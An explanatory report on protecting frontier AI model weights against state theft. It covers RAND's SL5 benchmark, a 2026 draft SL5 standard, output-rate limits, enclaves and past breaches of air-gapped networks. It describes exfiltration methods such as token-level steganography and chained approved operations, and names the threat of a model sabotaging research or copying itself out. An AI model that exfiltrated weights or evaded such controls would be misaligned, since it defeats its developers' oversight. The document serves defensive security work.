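# Protecting AI Model Weights Against Top-Priority State Operations

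## What does it mean to protect weights against a top-priority state operation?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they hold the model's abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, therefore guard the weights against theft. Theft by the intelligence services of leading states is the hardest to guard against. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection, the highest of which is Security Level 5, or SL5. In 2026 a group called the SL5 Task Force published the first draft of a standard that turns part of RAND's idea into written requirements.

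RAND singled out the weights because they combine everything that makes a frontier model hard to build: computing power, training data and years of improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the work and expense of developing the model, but still needs its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run it, at an estimated 2024 cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, so an attacker with a copy could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

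At those 2024 prices, saving money on training would hardly be enough to justify the largest operations RAND has in mind, which may cost up to $1 billion each. A state with that much to spend could pay for several training runs. But it could not buy time so easily, and according to the same agenda, a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage. Nevo writes in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a national crash programme for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

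The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

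### The attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1, a hobbyist with a few days and $1,000, to OC5, the most capable operation any state can mount. OC4 and OC5 both describe states, and the difference between them is most of the reason SL5 is expensive.

OC4 operations are routine for a leading intelligence service. RAND compares such an operation to 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical break-ins spending a year and up to $10 million on one target. The leading states can run more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. Each is equivalent to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything published, working for years with up to $1 billion. That budget covers only the specific operation. The attacker also has infrastructure and access that the state has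 built up over decades, and tools it has already paid for, so the price of any single hacking technique is a poor guide to what it costs such an attacker to use it.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not know about and that has no fix. Criminal groups find or buy single zero-days, while a leading state can hold a stock of them.

RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with common defences, plus any specific defence that the method targets. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. The scores are rounded, rough averages of divergent opinions, and the experts disagreed most about zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks (explained below).

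| Method of attack | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with services and equipment the company uses | over 80% | over 80% |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% |
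| Side-channel attack | 20–40% | 40–60% |

Against an ordinary company, a routine state operation already does very well with zero-days and corrupted equipment, so a top-priority operation (OC5) has little room to do better with those methods. The two differ more in methods that involve buildings, staff and disconnected networks. A company that has only improved its software security has done little to defend against what sets OC5 apart.

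### A carefully hedged definition

RAND (2024) defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the OC5 class. A system can therefore meet the definition without proof that it works, and even if some of these operations would succeed.

For the four lower levels, RAND forecasts that a system "can likely thwart" the matching class of attacker. For the top level, it says only that this "could plausibly be claimed", which is weaker because it means only that a competent person could make a credible case. RAND had reason to use the weaker wording, since its experts disagreed even about whether any system could reach the top level. Nobody has a good way to test whether one has, because no company can hire a thousand people with unpublished expertise to attack it for several years. Having detected no intrusions is also little evidence of security,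 because most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

RAND's definition of SL5 requires a system to stop "most" top-priority operations, the same word it uses for routine state operations. But a theft of weights needs to succeed only once, and nobody can take the copy back. Suppose an SL5 system stops four out of five top-priority operations, and three states each try once, independently. All three fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so the system meets the definition even though the weights have a roughly even chance of being stolen. Elsewhere in the same report, RAND describes SL5 more loosely as a system that "is protected from" top-priority operations, which is more than the definition requires.

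### What RAND thought it would take

Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that RAND's experts thought a system at that level would need. RAND offers the lists for calibration and explicitly not as a compliance standard. The SL5 benchmark includes everything from the four lower levels and adds the following:

**Isolated storage.** The weights sit on an air-gapped network, which has no network connection to the outside world. RAND makes an exception for the copies that answer customers' requests. For the other copies, the rules on moving data are so strict that even people with approved access could not carry large amounts out of the room.

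**Side channels.** A side channel is an unintended physical or timing signal, such as a machine's power use or the time it takes to answer, from which an observer can infer what the machine is processing. RAND's countermeasures include added noise and deliberate delays, and the model must take the same time over every answer. (A covert channel is a related danger: compromised equipment gives off a signal on purpose to carry data out.)

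Key hardware components need formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. The proof covers every case the specification describes, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. However, a proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification or chips that the factory builds differently from the design.

Nobody, however senior, is left alone with the machines that hold the weights. There are more guards than at SL4, inspectors check the devices regularly and rigorously, and most of the hardware's means of communication are disabled.

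The weights are encrypted, and there is no recovery service or other backup route to the key, because an attacker could use it too. If a key is lost, the copy of the weights it encrypts is also lost.

**Protection equivalent to Top Secret.** The benchmark includes the protections the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, its marking for the most sensitive intelligence material. This item adds more requirements than any other because it brings in a whole body of government rules on buildings, staff and paperwork.

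**Restricted suppliers.** Hardware and software come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. This is a severe requirement for software, and it is hard to see how a company that buys its AI chips on the market could meet it for hardware.

Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection, because an attacker of this class can threaten or bribe them if the machines are too hard to breach.

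Two further items concern working habits. The security team looks for unknown flaws in its own systems before anyone else finds them. Security also takes priority over availability, so when a critical service on the isolated network breaks, engineers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose the fault.

RAND left out measures that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. The benchmark therefore collects the strictest measures that known engineering might supply, although several still had to be developed. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and its experts disagreed about whether a system with all the listed measures would meet the definition.

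### Eight layers, if they are independent

The last item on the list is "eight independent security layers". The number is two for SL3 and four for SL4. A layer here is a barrier that still holds when the others have failed. RAND attributes the need for so many to attackers who have many zero-days and other capabilities years ahead of public knowledge. It set its benchmarks through rounds of consultation with experts, not by formula, so the number eight is a judgement. A toy calculation shows why such a judgement makes sense.

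In a simple model, all defenders build their layers from the same 100 products, with a different product in each layer. An attacker has zero-days in a random selection of these products and can get through a layer only if he has one for the product it uses. An attacker with two zero-days has a 1 in 4,950 chance of getting through two layers, since both must match. He can't get through four layers, because he has only two zero-days.

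If the attacker has fifty exploits, the probability that he gets through is about 25 per cent against two layers, 5.9 per cent against four, and 0.29 per cent, or about one in 350, against eight. Unlike the first attacker, he has too many exploits for the defender to exhaust, so the defender can only hope that at least one layer is a product for which he has no exploit. Each added layer makes that more likely, which is the argument for using eight.

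The numbers are invented, and the reassuring result assumes that the layers share no vulnerable component, which is rarely true of real systems. Suppose all eight layers run on servers with the same firmware (the basic software built into a machine), that this firmware is one of the 100 products, and that a flaw in it lets the attacker switch off whatever runs on top. The attacker with fifty zero-days has a flaw in the firmware half the time, so his chance of getting through all eight layers rises from one in 350 to just over one in two. Even the attacker with two zero-days, whom four separate layers would have stopped for certain, now succeeds 2 per cent of the time.

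Hardening the shared firmware helps, but less than one might hope. If the defender cuts the chance of a usable firmware flaw to 5 per cent, the attacker with fifty zero-days still gets through about 5.3 per cent of the time. Doubling the layers from eight to sixteen would only lower that to about 5.0 per cent. Past a certain number of layers, the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on what the layers have in common.

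Besides firmware, eight layers may share a processor, a software library, a supplier, or an administrator with the right to change all of them. A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its security to hold. If the same component is in the trusted computing base of every layer, an attacker who compromises it can defeat them all, however many there are. The layers also have to cover every route to the weights. RAND gives the example of a system with otherwise comprehensive security and a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights somewhere else. A thief who finds that copy doesn't have to get through any of the eight layers.

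### From a benchmark to a draft standard

Labels such as "supervised access for everyone" are too general for a company to build from. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, set out to specify what companies should build. It has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

 

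The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs the Task Force. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it and wrote the draft with Yoav Tzfati and three other colleagues. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and government specialists. The people acknowledged in the draft include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

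*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a non-binding draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. A control is a single requirement, such as "enforce dual authorization", and the overlay adds proposed SL5 requirements to the existing text. The SL5 Task Force's online edition (2026), updated in June, lists 43 controls in ten families.

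SL5 would require far more than those 43. The draft covers only measures with long lead times. According to the draft, most controls from existing high-security baselines are also expected to apply, with a detailed mapping to follow in later versions. The long-lead measures come first because the Task Force wants companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of choosing. A company can change a password policy in a week, but it cannot put up a shielded building in six months or add a security feature to a chip whose design is already finished.

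The draft also protects more than RAND did. RAND looked only at the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Thiergart and colleagues cover four kinds of asset:

- "covered models", the models that a company itself designates as needing SL5
- research and software that could help an adversary build something comparable
- inputs, through which an attacker could poison a model or plant a backdoor
- outputs, from which an attacker could reconstruct a model's abilities

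Research belongs on the list because, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided he has the computers and engineers. A stolen weight file, by contrast, gives him immediate use of one model. Methods are also much harder to protect, since they are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

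The draft also widens the aims beyond confidentiality to include integrity (nobody has altered the asset) and availability (the asset is there when its owner needs it). Availability is hard to reconcile with RAND's benchmark, which sacrifices it wherever security is at stake. The draft also names the threat of an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, but leaves specific defences to later versions.

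The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research, where using a model internally is more profitable than serving it to customers. This makes the engineering easier because training and internal use can take place on an air-gapped network, whereas RAND had assumed that frontier models must be available online. Within that network, the draft puts the systems with direct access to the weights in weight enclaves, which are further isolated zones, each inside a single facility.

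## How would the weights be cut off from the outside world and still be used?

Cutting the weights off completely would protect them but make them useless, because researchers need to train and study the model and somebody has to be able to ask it questions. The SL5 draft standard proposes an air-gapped network big enough for a company's researchers to work on. This network would contain weight enclaves that run very little software and let very little data out.

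### One network inside another

Thiergart and colleagues call the outer part the SL5 Network. Nothing on it is open to the public, but it can cover several sites. A company could have two distant data centres and an office in San Francisco on the same isolated network, as long as every site meets the SL5 requirements.

The rule that systems with direct access to the weights must run in an enclave covers training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), inference (running the finished model to get answers) and interpretability research (studying how a model works internally). Other machines on the network can send the model questions and receive answers, but cannot read the weights. The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", which is loose wording, because an enclave needs some connection to the surrounding network to receive questions.

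Inside an enclave, software runs only if it is on an approved list. The company tests each program and signs it cryptographically, and the AI chips check the signature before running the program. The draft bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and immediately sees what it does. A researcher with a new idea for examining the model has to write the code outside, submit it and wait. Researchers would have to change their habits a great deal, because popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, as RAND pointed out in 2024.

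A signature proves that somebody approved a program, but the program may still be harmful. RAND gives the example of code that returns the single weight at a chosen position. The code looks harmless, but anyone who can run it enough times can copy the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues add that a compromised computer could run several approved operations in an order nobody had reviewed, leaking information that no single operation would reveal. They suggest having the chip's firmware check the order, or approving only larger, pre-assembled operations. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for everyday training and research.

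The rules on the outer network are looser because a model that does AI research could write experiments faster than people could review them. Under the draft, the model runs in the enclave, and the experiments it writes run outside it, in confined environments with few privileges. The draft therefore allows unreviewed code on the isolated outer network, but never on the machines that hold the weights.

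An isolated network also needs new data, and an air gap does not protect against harmful data that the company brings in itself. Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area. Automated tools search it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools are not good enough against a sophisticated adversary.

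### What happens to training across several sites?

A line from San Francisco to a distant data centre must cross land the company doesn't control. The network is "air-gapped" there only in the sense that its traffic is encrypted. The draft requires each connection between sites to have at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, in line with the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". If an attacker knows a flaw in one device, the other still protects the data. However, the draft defines "different suppliers" only by who makes the encryptor, and two manufacturers may well use the same chip or software library.

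Both devices need US government FIPS 140-3 certification at Level 3 or above. The agency certifies stronger encryptors for the government and its contractors, and the draft suggests using those if the government cooperates. Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area also has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when it is encrypted.

Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that all this is enough, and they ask for evidence on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryptors in a row. For now, their draft rules out sending the weights over such a link. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no direct network link may join two enclaves. Any transfer above the enclave's limit on outgoing data has to go on encrypted physical media, such as a disk that someone carries to the other site.

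This is a serious problem for companies that train one model at several sites. Usually, each site processes a share of the training data and uses it to compute gradients, which show how to adjust the weights. The sites then combine their gradients before continuing. A full set of gradients contains a number for every weight, so without compression it is about as large as the model.

For a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), each site would send about a terabyte at every exchange, which a courier can easily carry. One terabyte a day is equivalent to a steady 93 megabits per second, an ordinary home broadband speed. The delay matters much more than the volume, because ordinary training exchanges gradients many times an hour. With one delivery a day, a 100-day training run would get 100 exchanges.

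Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, or may need very different methods. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients by disk. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and each site can spend a long time generating and scoring attempts without exchanging data with the others. If no such method works, a company can train a protected model only on the chips it can fit into one facility.

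Disks are also risky, because removable media are the usual way in and out of air-gapped networks. A fast encrypted link between enclaves would remove the need for couriers and make normal training possible again. But a thief inside the enclave could use it to send the weights out quickly, and the encryption would be the only safeguard. The design in the draft therefore has to either rely on the encryptors or keep the outgoing line slow.

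### A limit on outgoing data

The slow line is the draft's last defence. It is meant to work even if an attacker controls machines inside the enclave, has evaded all monitoring and is sending out the weights disguised as ordinary answers. Hardware at the boundary passes only a fixed amount of data per second, whatever the data is, so the defence doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft. If the line is slow enough, copying the model takes decades, by which time the model is obsolete.

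In 2024, RAND proposed limits of this kind for its lower security levels. In one of its SL3 examples, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns only 400 KB an hour, or about 890 bits per second. That adds up to about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 per cent of a 1 TB model. RAND's text also gives a figure of about 100 bits per second, which makes sense as a researcher's reading speed but is far too low for the limit itself.

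In another of RAND's examples, up to 50 approved researchers each have an account with a quota of 1 GB a month. One dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to take out 1 TB. Fifty dishonest researchers, or one attacker who had taken over all 50 accounts, would need 20 months.

Thieves may not need the whole terabyte. Models often store each weight in 16 bits but still perform decently at 4 bits, so a quarter of the data could be enough. Many models also consist of "experts", only some of which work on any given question, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. Together, these savings would reduce 1 TB to about 60 GB. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less. Stealing a tenth would take the 50 accounts only two months.

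| Limit on a 1 TB model | Data out per year | Time to copy all of it | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the model a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the model a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |

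For the same kind of access, RAND itself suggests keeping total output below about 1 per cent of the model a year, but the 50 accounts would reach 60 per cent if they all used their full quotas. A limit on the total is therefore needed as well as a quota for each person.

At SL4, RAND limits the total data leaving over all connections to perhaps 5 per cent of the model a year, and wants hardware to enforce the limit. An attacker who needs only a tenth of the model would still have it in two years. A top-priority state operation lasts for years by definition, so SL5 would need a tighter limit. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set one, saying only that it should depend on the size of the model and on how long a theft would have to take.

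Suppose a company wants to protect a 1 TB model for ten years against a thief who needs a tenth of it. The enclave can then send out at most 1 per cent of the model's size each year, or about 2,500 bits per second. Identifying one token in a typical vocabulary of 130,000 takes about 17 bits, so the whole enclave could send out about 150 tokens per second. A handful of copies of a fast model could produce that many, but a company that is automating its research would want to run thousands of copies.

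Compression would help somewhat, but the draft's plan relies mainly on sending less out of the enclave. The enclave can delete the model's "thinking" (the working notes it writes before an answer), combine results before they leave, or release only a high-level plan for an experiment and have weaker models outside carry it out. Systems that need a lot of the model's output can also move into the enclave if their code passes the tests there.

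RAND's experts disagreed about how much an attacker could take through legitimate questions alone. Some thought it very easy to extract the weights from a model's answers, and others thought it obviously infeasible. RAND cites work in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix. That is much less than a whole model, but nobody knows how much of a model a thief needs, and RAND says that setting the right limit will take more research. The times in the table are no more reliable than the tenfold discount, which is a guess.

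The limit also doesn't protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key could get out in about a third of a second under RAND's limit of 400 KB an hour. A thief who had already stolen one of the encrypted disks that travel between sites would need only that key to read it. Research ideas, which the draft is also meant to protect, can be nearly as small.

The count might miss some signals, because a compromised machine can hide information in the exact timing of its messages or in parts of the message headers that nobody reads. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway that would remove such signals from the traffic of an AI data centre. It is meant to let an outside inspector check what the machines are doing without exposing private data, but a weight enclave would need to remove the same signals. The gateway is only a design so far, and no demonstration device has been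 developed.

### Why a public chatbot does not fit

Thiergart and colleagues note that a limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need. They add that a company would otherwise need different controls.

A mass-market service falls far short of meeting the condition. A service producing a trillion tokens a day, at 17 bits each, would send out about 2 TB of answers daily, twice the size of a 1 TB model. Any connection fast enough to serve its customers would therefore also be fast enough to carry out the weights. The service would use up a year's allowance under RAND's SL4 limit in 34 minutes.

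A thief couldn't use all of that capacity, because he receives only the answers to his own questions, and monitoring should catch answers made entirely of stolen data, which would be gibberish. But he doesn't need all of it. Suppose he has compromised the machines that write the answers, and they hide one bit in each token by choosing between two equally good words. If his accounts receive 1 per cent of the service's output, he collects 1.25 GB a day, or a tenth of the model in 80 days. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, generating those answers would cost the company about $4 million. The company would surely charge him more than that, but a top-priority operation has a budget of up to $1 billion.

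RAND also suggests limiting each customer to, for instance, 100 tokens per second, but a state can open many accounts. Monitoring might still detect a group of accounts that together make up 1 per cent of the company's sales. This is weaker protection than a slow cable because it depends on somebody recognising the theft.

RAND's SL5 benchmark avoids this conflict by exempting copies that serve customers, and the draft standard does so by concentrating on internal use. A company could then keep its best model in an enclave and sell a weaker one. This works only if the company can afford to keep its best model off the market and the weaker model isn't worth stealing.

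### RAND's secure inference data center

A third possibility is to serve only a few customers, who have unusual needs and will tolerate inconvenience. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility called a secure inference data center (SIDC), which runs trained models and does no training. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

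With so few users, much less data has to leave the facility. If 1,000 government analysts each receive 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, the total is about 21 MB a day. That is less than 8 GB a year, or under 1 per cent of the size of a 1 TB model, so the facility could tightly limit outgoing data and still answer everybody.

The design starts with strict partitioning, which divides the facility into separate parts so that a break-in at one doesn't give the attacker the rest. It also uses data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Typically, one side has a light source and the other has a light sensor, so data can't travel back even if an attacker takes over the computers on both sides.

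Because a diode carries data in only one direction, the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat it or add extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. Ordinary internet connections depend on constant confirmation, so they don't work across a diode. A diode also doesn't block harmful data travelling in the permitted direction.

For some jobs, one-way traffic is enough. RAND's SL4 benchmark uses diodes to send monitoring logs to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. A facility that uses the model to answer questions needs a path in and a path out, and an attacker could in principle send commands through one and receive stolen data through the other. Diodes still help here because they force all traffic through a few known points, where simple devices can check its format and limit its volume.

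RAND wants formal verification for the protocols, the rules by which the separate parts exchange messages. If a protocol accepted only text of a fixed length, for example, formal verification would mean proving that the component enforcing it rejects everything else. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, so RAND wants each part of the facility to have as few features as possible.

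*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk from March 2026 (Comer and Young, 2026), gives more detail on how one might arrive at such a design. It describes an exercise in protecting an AI data centre from a state. Comer and Young listed every step the data centre had to perform, cut as many steps and features as they could, and defined what each remaining component was allowed to do. They ended up with fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tight restrictions on what may physically enter, and as few people on site as possible. The service was to be "delay-tolerant, intermittent", so users would have to wait for answers and accept that the system is sometimes unavailable. The slides don't mention SIDCs by name, but Steve Comer works at RAND and the design choices are very similar.

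Comer and Young also concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". The SL5 draft standard does more or less this by adding requirements to a general government catalogue. Its task is harder, though, because it has to allow for training and for researchers who constantly change their code, and a facility with fixed software can't support either.

RAND says that SIDCs can be implemented today with "proven technologies", though two years earlier it had judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Much of the difference probably comes from the narrower task, because an SIDC does no training, does not serve the general public and rarely changes its software. The main parts plausibly exist, since data diodes are established products and engineers have verified small programs before.

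RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so "today" can only mean that they could start now with existing parts, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. They would still have to show that the parts work together and that a model runs at a useful speed on the result. The AI chips are a particular difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues find that the chips on sale fall short of SL5, and a customer for only a few such buildings is unlikely to get a frontier AI chip designed from scratch. Partitioning can reduce the damage that a compromised chip does, but the chip still has to handle the weights.

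The limits on use may also exclude some of the intended users. A system that is slow and sometimes unavailable could work well for analysing intelligence reports overnight, but it would suit emergency response poorly unless the emergency service needs it mainly for planning. Fixed software gives an attacker few chances to tamper with it, but it also prevents operators from quickly fixing a flaw that someone discovers. Every new model also has to come in through the same restricted entry point.

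An SIDC can't train that model, so the weights have to be brought in from elsewhere. If a state has already copied them at the data centre where the company trained the model, securing another copy in the SIDC achieves very little.

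## Have air-gapped networks kept state attackers out?

No. Attackers who work for states, or appear to, have been getting malware onto isolated networks since at least 2008, usually on USB drives that the victims' staff carried in. But none of the well-documented cases shows outside hackers removing anything close to a terabyte, or even the roughly 60 GB that might be enough for a useful copy of a 1 TB model.

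"Breaching" an air gap can mean several things. An attacker has to get code onto the isolated network. To react to what the code finds there, he also has to get instructions in. If he wants to steal data rather than cause damage, he then has to get the data out. Newspapers will call a network breached even when a worm has only arrived on a stray USB drive, without receiving instructions or sending data out.

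### agent.btz and Stuxnet

In 2008, somebody plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop with access to US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The drive carried agent.btz, a worm that copied itself onto every removable drive connected to an infected computer and ran as soon as somebody plugged that drive into another computer. It spread this way to SIPRNet, the US military's worldwide network for secret material, which is separate from the internet. *AgentBTZ*, a newsletter article by FirstFactCheck, is not the strongest source, but it quotes Richard George of the National Security Agency, who remembers getting a note about malware on SIPRNet during a meeting with the President.

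Military habits had made it easy to infect air-gapped networks. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* quotes Henkel, then a junior 22-year-old, who watched pilots use the same drives on classified and unclassified computers. Some of the drives came from shops in Kabul. America's enemies noticed and were soon selling infected drives to the local vendors.

agent.btz collected information and sent it to a remote server whenever it could. A computer on SIPRNet had no ordinary route to that server, so anything secret would probably have had to leave on a drive. The worm did write logs to drives, but the public accounts don't establish that any secret files got out. A 2016 American government report blamed one or more Russian groups. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company that surveyed malware of this kind, notes that experts disagree about which group it was.

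Stuxnet, which researchers found in 2010, is the most famous case. It also travelled on USB drives. According to the security firm Symantec's analysis, recounted in Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, a flaw in Windows let the worm start from a drive by itself. More than half of the computers it infected were Iranian, and its makers designed it to sabotage machinery run by a single type of control system. Most analysts believe the target was the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

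Stuxnet is only partly comparable to the theft of weights. Its makers built the sabotage plan into the worm before releasing it, so it needed no further instructions and, unlike a theft, did not have to send any data out. It more closely resembles another threat that the SL5 draft standard covers, in which an attacker secretly alters a model.

### GoldenJackal

An espionage group called GoldenJackal achieved much more. ESET described its methods in 2024 but couldn't tie the group to a state, though there is one weak clue that its developers speak Russian.

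By August 2019 the group controlled an internet-connected computer at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. ESET doesn't know how the group got in. When somebody plugged a USB drive into the computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive, probably disguised as a folder. Somebody then opened the false folder on an isolated computer, which installed the malware. The malware wrote a description of the isolated computer to the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the connected computer, that computer sent the description to the attackers' server, which sent back new programs. The isolated computer ran them on the drive's next trip, without anyone having to click on anything.

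The attackers could therefore get code and instructions onto the isolated computer, carried unknowingly by embassy staff. The evidence that they got data out is less direct. On the connected computer, ESET found a tool that gathered files from USB drives and sent them to the attackers. ESET never found the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive, and it does not say how much data the group took.

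GoldenJackal used a second set of tools against a government organisation in the European Union from May 2022 to March 2024. One tool normally took only recent documents of up to 20 MB. A 1 TB model would have to be split into 50,000 files to fit that limit. But the tool did not apply its size and age limits to files whose names contained words such as "pass", "login" or "key". If a thief already had an encrypted copy of the weights, one such file could be enough to decrypt it.

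### Seventeen toolkits in fifteen years

Every toolkit for attacking air-gapped networks that ESET knew of in 2021 used USB drives. ESET calls these toolkits "frameworks", meaning sets of malicious programs that pass information between an isolated computer and an attacker. Its survey covered 17 of them over 15 years, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 were for espionage (at least one also did sabotage), and all attacked Windows. ESET found no case in which attackers had crossed an air gap by radio, sound or heat, although researchers have shown that such signals can work.

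About half of the malware frameworks carried data in one direction only, bringing stolen files out on a drive. The attacker couldn't send new orders, so the malware had to follow a plan fixed in advance. That might be enough for stealing weights, since the attacker knows what to take, but the plan would also require knowing beforehand where the weights are stored and what protects them.

Most malware frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks worked remotely, by infecting a connected computer and waiting for someone to carry a drive between it and the isolated one. A few seem to have relied on a person on site to bring in a prepared drive and take it away. Measures that stop a company's staff from carrying infected drives by accident may not stop someone who does it on purpose.

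Nobody seems to have published a newer count, but adding GoldenJackal's two toolkits and one that North Korean hackers were using in December 2025 would bring the total to at least 20. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the North Korean tools. One program turns a USB drive into a two-way relay that carries commands in and results out. Another hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which infect the next computer when its user opens one. Park doesn't name an isolated network that the tools got into.

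The evidence is similar for SnakeDisk, a 2025 USB worm from a group aligned with China. IBM's *Hive0154, también conocido como Mustang Panda, lanza la puerta trasera Toneshell actualizada* suggests that the group may be trying to reach isolated government systems in Thailand. However, the worm runs only on machines with a Thai internet address, which a properly isolated machine would not have.

### Ten years on a network without internet

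In June 2026, the security company Sygnia published an investigation of a break-in that had lasted nearly a decade, with no reported use of USB drives. Sygnia calls it Operation Highland and blames Velvet Ant, a group linked to China. Sygnia hasn't named the victim or, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*, said how the group first got in.

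According to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau*, the attackers reached the isolated part of the network by sending ordinary-looking web requests to a public server. That server passed the requests to an internal one, which the attackers had altered so that it opened a connection to the isolated network. They also replaced the software that checks passwords there, which let them record every login and command on the machines they had compromised.

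This network was not air-gapped under the definition used for SL5, although several news reports call it that. It had no direct connection to the internet, but it was connected indirectly through two sets of intermediate machines. Mistaking such a network for an air-gapped one is presumably common, because an organisation can check each connection separately, find nothing wrong, and miss the route that the connections form together.

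The machines in Operation Highland also ran Linux, as most AI clusters do, so it isn't very reassuring that all 17 frameworks ESET studied attacked Windows.

| Intrusion | Code in | Instructions in | Data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent.btz (2008) | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Stuxnet (found in 2010) | Yes | Not needed for the sabotage | Not needed for the sabotage |
| GoldenJackal at the embassy (2019) | Yes | Yes, by USB drive | Very likely, amount unknown |
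| North Korean tools (found in 2025) | Possible, no breached network named | Possible | Possible |
| Velvet Ant (from 2016) | Yes, through linked servers | Yes, by web request | Possible, amount unknown |

### How far can one trust this record?

The public record of attacks on air-gapped networks is a poor basis for estimating how often air gaps fail, because it includes only attacks that got far enough to leave traces and that somebody later discovered and made public. When an air gap stops an attack, the defenders may never notice, and if they do, they have little reason to announce it. The most successful attacks are also missing, because nobody has found them.

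The survey's count of 17 frameworks in 15 years, about one a year, is probably too low. Security companies find much of their malware through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and ESET points out that isolated computers don't send any. Three of the 17 are in the survey only because of Vault 7, a leak of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. The documents describe those three as in operation between 2013 and 2016, but ESET has never found a sample of them. Researchers also may not fully understand the malware they do find. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "airgaps"* describes Ramsay, a toolkit from 2020 that gathered documents into a hidden folder. ESET couldn't work out how its operators then retrieved the documents from isolated machines.

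A better argument for air gaps is that many of the victims ran theirs badly. Embassy staff moved drives between connected and isolated computers, and American pilots did the same with drives from the market. Over three-quarters of the frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a drive. When announcing its survey, ESET (2021) recommended removing or disabling USB ports and cleaning any drive before it goes into an isolated machine. Following this advice strictly would probably have stopped most of these intrusions.

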